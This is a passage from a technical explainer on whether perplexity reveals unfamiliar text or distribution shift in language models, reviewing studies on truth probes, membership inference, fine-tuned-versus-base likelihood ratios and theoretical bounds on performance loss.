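Prompts with lower perplexity usually worked better, but on some tasks the relationship disappeared or reversed. On IMDB, a prompt's perplexity under OPT correlated at +0.35 with the log probability of the correct label, so less familiar prompts tended to do better. The correlation is statistically significant, but Gonen and colleagues do not explain it.

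Part of the relationship between a prompt's perplexity and the model's performance can come from a single feature of the wording. In a single-word translation task, the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right answer was between −0.44 and −0.48 for OPT in all nine languages. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results. Among only the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation was weaker, at −0.28 to −0.38.

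Gonen and colleagues also chose the three prompts with the lowest perplexity for each task. Compared with the handwritten prompts, these raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 points for Bloom. Results for individual tasks ranged from a gain of 10 points for both models on Newspop to a loss of 12.5 points for Bloom on AG News, where the correlation had been −0.44.

All of these comparisons change the wording of an instruction while keeping the inputs the same, so they do not show whether a model does worse on unfamiliar inputs.

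### Probing true and false statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the inputs instead. Earlier research had found that a language model's activations differ between true and false statements, so a probe (a small classifier trained on those activations) can separate the two. Haller and colleagues tested whether this separation holds when the same facts are worded unusually.

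They used ten models and four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The others are question sets: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning, and 11 topics from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For these three, they joined each question to one of its possible answers to make a true or false item. They then altered the items in several ways:

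- adding between one and five typos
- inserting a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- changing the word order to imitate Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have")
- negating the statement, which also reverses whether it is true
- translating it into French or Spanish

For each altered version of a dataset, Haller and colleagues computed the average perplexity and the AUROC with which a probe separated true statements from false ones. One probe was a three-layer neural network and another was linear, and both used the activations at the last token. For a third method, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Because they trained new probes for every version, a lower AUROC means that true and false statements had become harder to separate using the activations, not merely that an old probe had failed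 on new inputs.

With Llama 3.1 8B and the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose. To compare models, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the AUROC as a function of average perplexity. The slopes for the three-layer probe were as follows, with more negative numbers for a steeper decline:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
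|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
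| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

Every slope for the Llama and OLMo models is negative. The Gemma models are exceptions to the paper's general conclusion that the separation declines regardless of model. None of the slopes for Gemma 3 4B is more than one standard error from zero, and the separation for the 12B model declines clearly only on True-False and TruthfulQA. With P(True), the 4B model has positive slopes on all three question sets, though these are also uncertain. With the linear probe, both Gemma models have slopes of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on the question sets, which suggests that the probe never learned to separate the statements rather than that the models' knowledge is robust.

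The signs of these slopes are more informative than their sizes. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and cannot go below −1, so a value of −5.30 must depend on the scale of the perplexities. If the alterations raised perplexity from 10 to 20 for one model and from 10 to 60 for another, and AUROC fell by 20 points for both, the first model's slope would be five times as steep despite the equal drop in AUROC. Llama 3.1 70B may have the steepest slopes partly because its perplexity rose less. With P(True), however, its slope on True-False was −0.37, flatter than the 8B model's −0.64 and the 3B model's −0.71.

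The decline persisted when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The probes started from a higher AUROC, but it fell slightly more steeply than on the full set, with a slope of −0.67 instead of −0.53 for the three-layer probe.

### Translations and topics that do not fit

Two of their results count against perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity. In the first, typos and changes to punctuation and word order reduced AUROC on True-False roughly in proportion to the increase in Llama's perplexity. Translation into French and Spanish reduced AUROC more but did not measurably raise perplexity, so a monitor that relied on perplexity would have missed the change that reduced AUROC the most.

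A likely reason is that perplexity averages over every token, and only a few of those tokens express the fact. The web contains plenty of French, so a model can predict ordinary French sentences well even if a particular fact appears mostly in English in its training data. The comparison across languages is also imperfect, because the tokeniser may split French words into more pieces, some of them easy to predict. The translation program may also have changed the meaning of some statements.

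The second result, from all 57 MMLU topics, is that topics with low perplexity often did not have the flattest slopes. They should have if low perplexity indicates good coverage in the training data and good coverage makes knowledge robust. Electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80. Haller and colleagues conclude that more training data on a topic may do little to make knowledge of it robust.

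Question length could also explain the results. World history questions are about 13 times as long as electrical engineering questions. The five topics with the longest questions (three in history, plus professional law and professional medicine) also have the five steepest slopes, and all five have perplexities of 8.5 or less. A longer question gives the model more context, which lowers perplexity regardless of how well the training data cover the topic. Longer questions also contain more stray punctuation marks. The topic results are therefore weak evidence about coverage, but they show that perplexity is a poor guide to coverage when texts differ greatly in length.

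### Comparing perplexity with the training corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data, so one can directly check the assumption that text more familiar from training has lower perplexity. Haller and colleagues counted how often each 6-gram of a statement occurs in this data, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Over 12 versions of True-False, this score had a correlation of −0.69 with the average perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct, so versions with more common 6-grams tended to have lower perplexity.

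With only twelve points, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to −0.9. Even this interval assumes that the versions are independent, but several differ only in the number of typos or punctuation marks. A typo also changes every 6-gram that contains it and raises perplexity, so the two measures would be correlated even if perplexity were insensitive to more natural differences between texts. Because each point is an average over a whole dataset, the correlation does not show that perplexity can rank single statements by familiarity.

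The 57 MMLU topics provide a larger comparison without artificial typos. Llama's perplexity and the 6-gram score have a correlation of about −0.59 across these topics, so one measure accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. The correlation may be weakened because the 6-gram counts come from OLMo's corpus rather than Llama's, and it may be strengthened by differences in question length.

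Haller and colleagues repeated their main analysis with 6-gram counts in place of perplexity. For OLMo 7B Instruct, the AUROC again fell as the statements became less familiar, with slopes of 0.36 for P(True) and 0.91 for the three-layer probe (positive because a high count means a familiar statement). They describe this decline as more pronounced than the one with perplexity, but they compare it with the perplexity slopes of Llama 3.1 8B (−0.64 and −0.46). OLMo's own perplexity slopes were −0.54 and −1.37, both steeper than its 6-gram slopes. The mistake does not affect their main finding, since the AUROC fell under both measures.

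The link between surprise and simple counts may also weaken as a model trains. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared the surprise of Pythia-70M, a small open model, at metaphors with ratings of how novel the metaphors are. After 268 million tokens of training, the correlation was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 correlation between the ratings and the rarity of the words in the training data. After 15 billion tokens, the correlation for surprise had dropped to 0.46, while the one for rarity was unchanged. Perhaps the model first learned how common each word is and later learned to predict rare words from their context.

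### Was this text in the training data?

A stricter test of perplexity is membership inference, which means determining whether a model was trained on a particular text. This matters to authors who suspect that a developer used their work, and to anyone checking whether test questions leaked into the training data. The simplest method ranks texts by perplexity and treats those with the lowest values as members of the training set.

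Many benchmarks use dates to separate texts in a model's training data from texts outside it. WikiMIA compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC for perplexity of 0.60 to 0.69 on WikiMIA with five models, and 0.22 to 0.59 on BookMIA, a similar benchmark made from books. At the low end, books outside the training data usually had lower perplexity than books in it.

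Even the better scores on WikiMIA may have little to do with whether the model was trained on the articles. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a classifier that used only which words an article contained and had no access to the model. It identified 94.7 percent of members with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, perplexity identified 12 to 14 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Old and new articles differ in content and style, so a score can separate them without detecting membership.

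Wang and colleagues removed this difference by using a model saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, the texts before and after that point come from the same distribution, but the saved model has trained only on the earlier ones. For Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUROC of the average surprise, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does, was between 0.506 and 0.513, which is indistinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 0.013.

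This failure is not evidence against perplexity as a measure of distribution shift. Members and non-members came from the same distribution, so a model that has learned the distribution instead of memorising examples should assign similar perplexities to both groups. A good measure of distance from the training distribution would therefore produce an AUROC near 0.5.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat higher figures in *OLMo-Detect*, using a different method. They took nine kinds of training data from OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, and matched members to non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. They discarded any non-member with 20 percent or more of its 13-grams in the training data. Perplexity's AUROC averaged 0.65 and rose with model size, from 0.60 for the 1B model to 0.69 for the 32B model. The best of 15 methods that needed no labelled examples,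 which adjusts the surprise for how well a text compresses, reached only 0.68.

For data from the first and largest stage of training, perplexity's AUROC was 0.56. The average was higher mainly because of curated mathematics problems. The better methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.57 on mathematical text from the web. Repetition does not explain the gap. Ordinary web pages in the benchmark had appeared in training nine times on average, compared with six for GSM8K problems, but the AUROC for the web pages was 0.62.

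When Shi and colleagues sampled members at random instead of matching them to non-members, perplexity's AUROC rose significantly in four of the seven domains they tested and fell in two. It rose by 0.29 on web mathematics. The kind of text evidently affects perplexity much more than membership does.

### How much one document changes perplexity

Measuring the effect of training on a text requires two models that differ only in whether they trained on it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this by rerunning the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before its instruction tuning. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The inserted documents replaced 0.135 percent of the training tokens. They compared the resulting model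 with the Allen Institute's own, which was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order.

In the 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it trained on once, the inserted document's log-likelihood rose by 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's. This lowers perplexity by about 2 percent, for example from 10 to 9.8. Perplexity varies far more than that between documents, so perplexity alone separated inserted documents from their partners with an AUROC of only 0.519. Comparing each document's likelihood under the two models removed most of the differences in difficulty and raised the AUROC to 0.767, but this method still detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

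The documents that neither model had trained on provide better evidence about distribution shift. About 90 percent of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers on arXiv. The log-likelihood of arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues held out rose by 0.0421 nats per token, almost twice the 0.0232 that an inserted arXiv paper gained from its own inclusion. Training on similar papers therefore reduced perplexity more than training once on the paper itself. This experiment supports the assumption that perplexity falls as the training data contain more text of the same kind. However, among the types of document with few insertions, those with more inserted tokens did not always gain more.

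For arXiv papers, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.159 nats per token with 8 copies to 0.726 with 32. The larger gain would cut perplexity by about half. The effect of a single copy fades as training continues. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates, at most 21 percent of the initial gain remained at the end. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the training data contained many similar texts or many copies of the same text, or that the model was trained on the text recently.

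Formatting also affects the scores. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as text derived from LaTeX, the typesetting language used to write them, and then scored the same papers as text extracted from PDF files. The gain was only about a third as large on the PDF version as on the LaTeX version. Much of what the model had learned from a paper was tied to its exact form, which agrees with the effect of typos and word order on the probes.

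Pooling many documents makes it much easier to detect whether they were in the training data, if the comparison is fair. With the nearly identical model as a reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that one side of the pairs had been in the training data. But when Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers from outside the training data with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

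## Where perplexity fails to reveal unfamiliar text

Random digits have a perplexity of 10 per digit, even for a perfect model trained on millions of them, because all ten digits are equally likely. A phrase repeated many times has a perplexity close to 1, even if the phrase was not in the training data. A monitor that flags high perplexity would therefore flag the familiar digits and accept the unfamiliar phrase.

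The average surprise per token is the entropy of the text source plus its divergence from the model (the cross-entropy identity). For the digits, all 2.30 nats are entropy, which gives a perplexity of about 10. If another source has an entropy of 0.5 nats per token and a divergence of 1 nat, its perplexity is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. This lower perplexity makes the other source look more familiar than the digits, although the model predicts it badly and predicts the digits as well as possible.

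### New text that is easy to predict

Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the tokens of an invented phrase average 10 nats of surprise the first time and 0.05 nats in every later copy. The perplexity is about 22,000 for one copy, 1.7 for twenty copies and 1.2 for a hundred.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the same effect in test data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other, and used its perplexity to detect altered pairs. When the first sentence ended with "and true is true" repeated five times, the AUROC was 0.196. When the second sentence nearly repeated the first but reversed its meaning with an antonym, the AUROC was 0.045, meaning that altered pairs had lower perplexity than ordinary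 ones in about 95 percent of comparisons. A simple classifier trained on examples of the altered pairs identified both kinds from their words alone, with AUROCs of at least 0.97.

Simple or conventional wording has a similar effect. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several short texts under OLMo 2 13B. A text made of repetitions and a well-formed text with very simple vocabulary and grammar had the lowest perplexities. Another well-formed text, which used the word "carrot" to describe a sound, had the highest.

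*Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after current AI systems rewrote them. The average was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-2 can't have trained on any of the rewrites, so their lower perplexity must come from more predictable wording.

A model can be almost certain of every token in a text that is not in its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages on four specialist subjects. They collected every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 percent of the 4,701 runs occurred word for word in the training data, and the share ranged from 25 percent for nuclear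 physics to 67 percent for drugs. About 21 percent repeated part of the prompt, which is easy to predict whatever the training data contain. The true share of matches may be somewhat higher, because the search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could have missed some.

### Length and tokenisation

Perplexity can depend heavily on a text's length, because the first tokens have little context and are harder to predict. Suppose the first 10 tokens have a surprise of 6 nats each and all later ones 3 nats. Texts of 10, 20 and 200 tokens from the same source then have perplexities of 403, 90 and 23. A threshold that suits long documents would flag nearly every short message as unfamiliar.

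Averaging over tokens is still much better than taking the total log-likelihood. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews, which are whole paragraphs, and tested it on SST-2, whose examples are one or two sentences from film reviews. Perplexity detected the change with an AUROC of 0.969. The total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0 because the familiar texts were much longer.

A difference in length can also make a poor detector look good. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested detectors that use the internal activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Saghir sorted ordinary and unusual texts into groups of similar length and compared equal numbers from each group. With lengths matched, one detector's AUROC on spam text messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530. Another's rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so differences in length had been hiding a useful score.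 These detectors don't use perplexity, but the same check works for any text score.

Tokenisation can make a rare word look more familiar than a common one, even within one model. Suppose a common four-letter word is a single token with a surprise of 3 nats, while the tokeniser splits a rare twelve-letter foreign word into six tokens with a total surprise of 12 nats, or 2 nats per token. The perplexity is then 20 for the common word and 7.4 for the rare one. Dividing the surprise by the number of letters instead gives 0.75 nats for the common word and 1 nat for the rare one, which restores the expected order.

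### Broad pretraining

A company that fine-tunes a language model on contracts may not be able to use perplexity to check whether a new document is a contract. The original model probably trained on thousands of recipes, so the fine-tuned model can still predict a recipe well. Low perplexity means that a text is predictable given everything the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning.

For a model without fine-tuning, the training data may be so broad that it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They scored five kinds of text from other sources by perplexity:

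| Text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.992 |
| Articles about long COVID | 0.895 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 |
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.651 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 |

By perplexity, the annual reports looked about as familiar as text from the Pile itself. This may be because their standard wording has low entropy, or because the Pile contains similar documents. Perplexity still averaged 0.776, better than Mahalanobis distance (0.678) and nearest-neighbour distance (0.653). Hofmann and colleagues' method reached 0.867. Like the two distance measures, it uses embeddings, but it learns which tokens to weight heavily instead of averaging them equally.

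They see several obstacles to repeating such tests on large language models. The training data are private, and so broad that it is hard to find texts clearly outside them. Models are also trained in several stages on different data, so it is unclear which distribution should count as P.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Arora and colleagues separate the features of a text into two kinds. Semantic features help determine the label, such as "beautifully" in a review that a classifier must mark as positive or negative. Background features are independent of the label, such as "movie" in a film review or "book" in a book review. A background shift mainly changes the style or domain. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, for instance when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers, a class absent from its training data.

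If φ_s and φ_b are the two sets of features, and they are independent of each other, then

p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b)

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background features drop out of the second formula because they are equally likely under every label, so a classifier's confidence should depend only on semantic features. Perplexity depends on p(x), and therefore on both kinds of feature, so variation in the background can hide a semantic change.

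Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets, using two scores to detect unfamiliar text. The first was the perplexity of GPT-2 after fine-tuning on each training set. The second was the probability of the most likely class according to a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data, where a low probability was the sign of unfamiliar text. SNLI and RTE, like MNLI, are collections of sentence pairs, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The results for eight of the pairs were as follows.

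| Training data | Test data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | New classes |
| Four encyclopedia topics | Other encyclopedia topics | 0.754 | 0.888 | New classes |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
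| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence was better in both semantic shifts. But five of the background shifts did little harm, with accuracy falling by less than two points or rising. Perplexity separated Yelp from SST-2 almost perfectly, although the SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data. In the semantic shifts, the text belongs to classes the classifier never learned, so all its answers are wrong, yet perplexity detected these shifts less well than most of the harmless ones.

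The evidence on semantic shift is limited to two pairs and small models. Model size also matters, since a larger RoBERTa largely closed the gap with perplexity when the data changed from IMDB to Yelp, perhaps because it had also learned some of the background features.

Neither perplexity nor confidence could detect most of the subtler changes. On IMDB reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence 0.637. On MNLI pairs with spelling errors in one word, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.439. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a few changed words have little effect on it.

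### The perplexity of a model's own output

Summarisers and translators often assign probabilities only to their output, given the input. The perplexity of that output measures the model's certainty about its answer and may reveal little about the input. Ren and colleagues (2022) found that a summariser trained on BBC news often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign high probability to a stock sentence like this even when it is unrelated to the article.

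The table compares output perplexity with relative Mahalanobis distance computed from output embeddings. The last column comes from Hofmann and colleagues, who repeated the perplexity test with models they had trained or fine-tuned for the same tasks.

| Task and unfamiliar texts | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Relative Mahalanobis, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
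| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 | 0.417 |
| Summaries: 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 | 0.529 |
| Summaries: stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.826 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.779 |
| Translation: the Koran | 0.657 | 0.939 | 0.718 |
| Translation: computing texts | 0.343 | 0.951 | 0.913 |
| Translation: film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 | 0.913 |
| Translation: legal texts | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.451 |

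In both studies, the summariser's output perplexity was lower on average for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the BBC articles it had trained on. The studies disagree on translation. Hofmann and colleagues argue that output perplexity suits translation because a sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty is a sign of unfamiliar input, while an article has many acceptable summaries. But that argument can't explain why perplexity worked so much worse for Ren and colleagues' translator, which was trained on the same collection as Hofmann's. Ren's translator trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann's for 100,000, which may be part of the reason, though other differences may also matter. How well output perplexity works evidently depends on details of training as well as on the task.

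None of the methods Ren and colleagues tried had an AUROC above 0.511 on the legal texts. In the newer tests, every detector given no examples of unfamiliar text accepted at least 88 percent of the legal texts as familiar. This failure may not be serious, because the translation model handled the legal texts better than the other new domains, and flagging them would have been of little use.

Output perplexity can still help to identify bad answers to familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5, then used Kendall's τ to compare the ratings with perplexity and relative Mahalanobis distance, treating low scores as predictions of high quality. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For BBC articles, τ was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the distance. For chat dialogues, perplexity's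 τ fell to 0.068. When they pooled four datasets, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance and 0.415 for the sum of the two rankings. The combination worked best because perplexity helped to rank summaries of familiar inputs while the distance identified unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The ideal score for telling Q from P is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), but perplexity uses only one of the two probabilities. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of perplexity-based detectors of AI-written text, which can misclassify fluent, formal human writing as machine-written because it has low perplexity under a language model.

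Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, take the second probability from the base model, meaning the pretrained model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model approximates the narrow training distribution, and the base model stands in for language in general. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = ln p_tuned(x) − ln p_base(x)

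and a low value marks a text as unfamiliar. The text's own unpredictability affects both terms, so most of it cancels, as in the likelihood ratios for images. For random digits, both models give each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the ratio stays near zero.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on contracts. The average surprises per token might be as follows:

| Text | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Λ per token | Perplexity, fine-tuned model |
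|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contract | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 7 |
| Complicated contract | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 55 |
| Recipe | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 25 |

Perplexity makes the complicated contract look less familiar than the recipe. The ratio groups the two contracts together and separates them from the recipe, because fine-tuning made both contracts easier and the recipe slightly harder to predict.

In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested the likelihood ratio, computed with GPT-2, as a baseline, and it did worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues later tried it with much larger models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama on familiar texts only, without class labels, and compared the ratio with the total log-likelihood under a single model. SNIPS and CLINC150 contain requests to digital assistants, with some types of request held out as unfamiliar. The last four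 rows cover collections of messages in which spam was the unfamiliar class.

| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts, IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

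The first row exaggerates the improvement because newsgroup posts are far longer than SST-2's sentences, which makes their total log-likelihoods lower. Perplexity would have removed most of this effect, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. Nearest-neighbour distance had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on this pair. The results for SNIPS and CLINC150 are better evidence because their requests are all short.

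The ratio, too, depends on length, because it is summed over tokens. At 0.5 nats per token, a familiar message of 10 tokens scores 5 and a post of 200 tokens scores 100. If the familiar texts are all long, even a short text from the same source could get an unusually low score. Length is unlikely to explain the perfect result on IMDB, because its reviews are long. Matching texts by length, as Saghir did, would be a useful check on the other results.

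### Where the ratio fails

Subtracting the base model's log-likelihood works only if the base model finds the unfamiliar text reasonably likely. Zhang and colleagues note that spammers misspell words in text messages to get past filters. The base model finds these misspellings improbable too, so the subtraction removes evidence that the message is unusual. The technical headers in SpamAssassin's emails also differ from ordinary language. With images, correcting for complexity similarly made pure noise harder to detect.

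Plain likelihood may also have done well on text messages partly because of their length. Spam messages in this collection tend to be longer than ordinary ones, which lowers their total log-likelihood even if their wording is no more unusual. One of Saghir's detectors fell almost to chance on the same collection after the messages were matched for length.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000. But this setup is effectively a spam classifier and would have no particular advantage with other kinds of unfamiliar text.

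Unfamiliar questions to a chatbot are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, with mathematics problems as familiar questions and three sets of general questions as unfamiliar ones. The ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 0.214, 0.130 and 0.968 on the three sets. In the first two, it usually ranked the general questions as more familiar than the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to short questions containing little information, but a lack of information would produce values near 0.5.

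They then had the model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer, given the question. This raised the AUROCs to 0.739, 0.751 and 0.988, because MetaMath often gave absurd answers to general questions. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, it calculated the percentage of states that have one.

For a model fine-tuned on law, however, the same score had AUROCs of 0.392, 0.131 and 0.005 on the same three sets of general questions. The ratio for the answer alone worked well for this model, with AUROCs of 0.908, 0.888 and 0.992. Its AUROCs for the mathematics model were also above 0.6 on all three sets, but two of them fell to 0.546 and 0.505 when easier school problems served as the familiar questions. Someone using the ratio for questions would therefore need examples of unfamiliar questions to find out which version works for a particular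 model.

The method also requires probabilities from both models, and a second pass through a large model for every text. Many companies that fine-tune an open model can get both models' probabilities. But for a general-purpose model trained on much of the web, there may be no broader model to compare it with.

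## Whether a measured shift predicts a loss of performance

Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet a classifier trained on film reviews was no less accurate on Yelp. A measured shift puts an upper limit on how much accuracy a model can lose, but only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, and the limit is often too loose to be useful.

### The basic guarantee

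Let ℓ(x) be a model's average loss on input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a classifier, this can be the probability of a wrong answer. If the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, ℓ(x) stays the same too, and only the frequency of each input changes. The average loss then rises by

Σ Q(x)ℓ(x) − Σ P(x)ℓ(x) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ℓ(x)

This sum is largest when ℓ is 1 on every input that has become more common and 0 on all the others. The rise is therefore at most the sum of all the increases in probability, which is the total variation distance:

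TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

It also equals the largest change in the probability of any event. By the same argument, the average loss can't fall by more than this amount.

In the mailbox example, newsletters rose from 25 to 30 percent of messages and work mail from 5 to 30 percent. The total variation distance is therefore 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so the spam filter's error rate can rise by at most 30 percentage points. It would rise by the full 30 points if the filter were right about every letter and wrong about everything else. A more realistic filter might get 1 percent of letters, 4 percent of newsletters and 20 percent of work mail wrong. Its error rate would rise from 2.7 to 7.6 percent, or by 4.9 points.

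Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D/2)

Total variation is the same in both directions, so D can be either D(Q‖P) or D(P‖Q), and the smaller one gives the tighter limit. For the mailbox, D(P‖Q) = 0.26 gives a limit of 0.36, and D(Q‖P) = 0.37 gives 0.43.

At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit on total variation (TV) reaches 1, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), gives a limit below 1 for any finite divergence D. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the two limits are equal at 1.594 nats, at about 0.89, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that. At 5 nats it gives 0.997, so a model could still fail almost completely.

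A large divergence doesn't imply a large loss of performance, either. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that total variation can be arbitrarily close to zero while the divergence is infinite. Suppose one new message in 1,000 is in Icelandic, the training distribution contains no Icelandic, and the other messages are distributed as before. Then D(Q‖P) is infinite, but the total variation distance is 0.001, so the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points.

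### A version for a limited class of models

Total variation is hard to use with images or text. Two folders of photographs will usually have no photograph in common, so the distance between the samples is 1 even if both come from the same distribution. It is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every possible set of inputs, while a classifier of a particular type can go wrong only on certain sets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, deal with both problems by considering only a limited family of classifiers. For any classifier h in the family, they prove that

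err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + S + λ

err_P and err_Q are the error rates on the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. S is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree, which is half the HΔH-divergence. λ is the lowest value of err_P + err_Q that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this lowest total:

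1. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most err_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
2. By the definition of S, they disagree on Q at most S more often than on P.
3. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) = λ.

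Suppose the family consists of filters that mark a message as spam if it is longer than some threshold. Two such filters disagree only about messages with lengths between their thresholds, so S is the largest change in the share of messages in any range of lengths. If all the mail switched to Icelandic but kept the same lengths, S would be zero, which is reasonable because these filters would treat the new mail the same way as the old.

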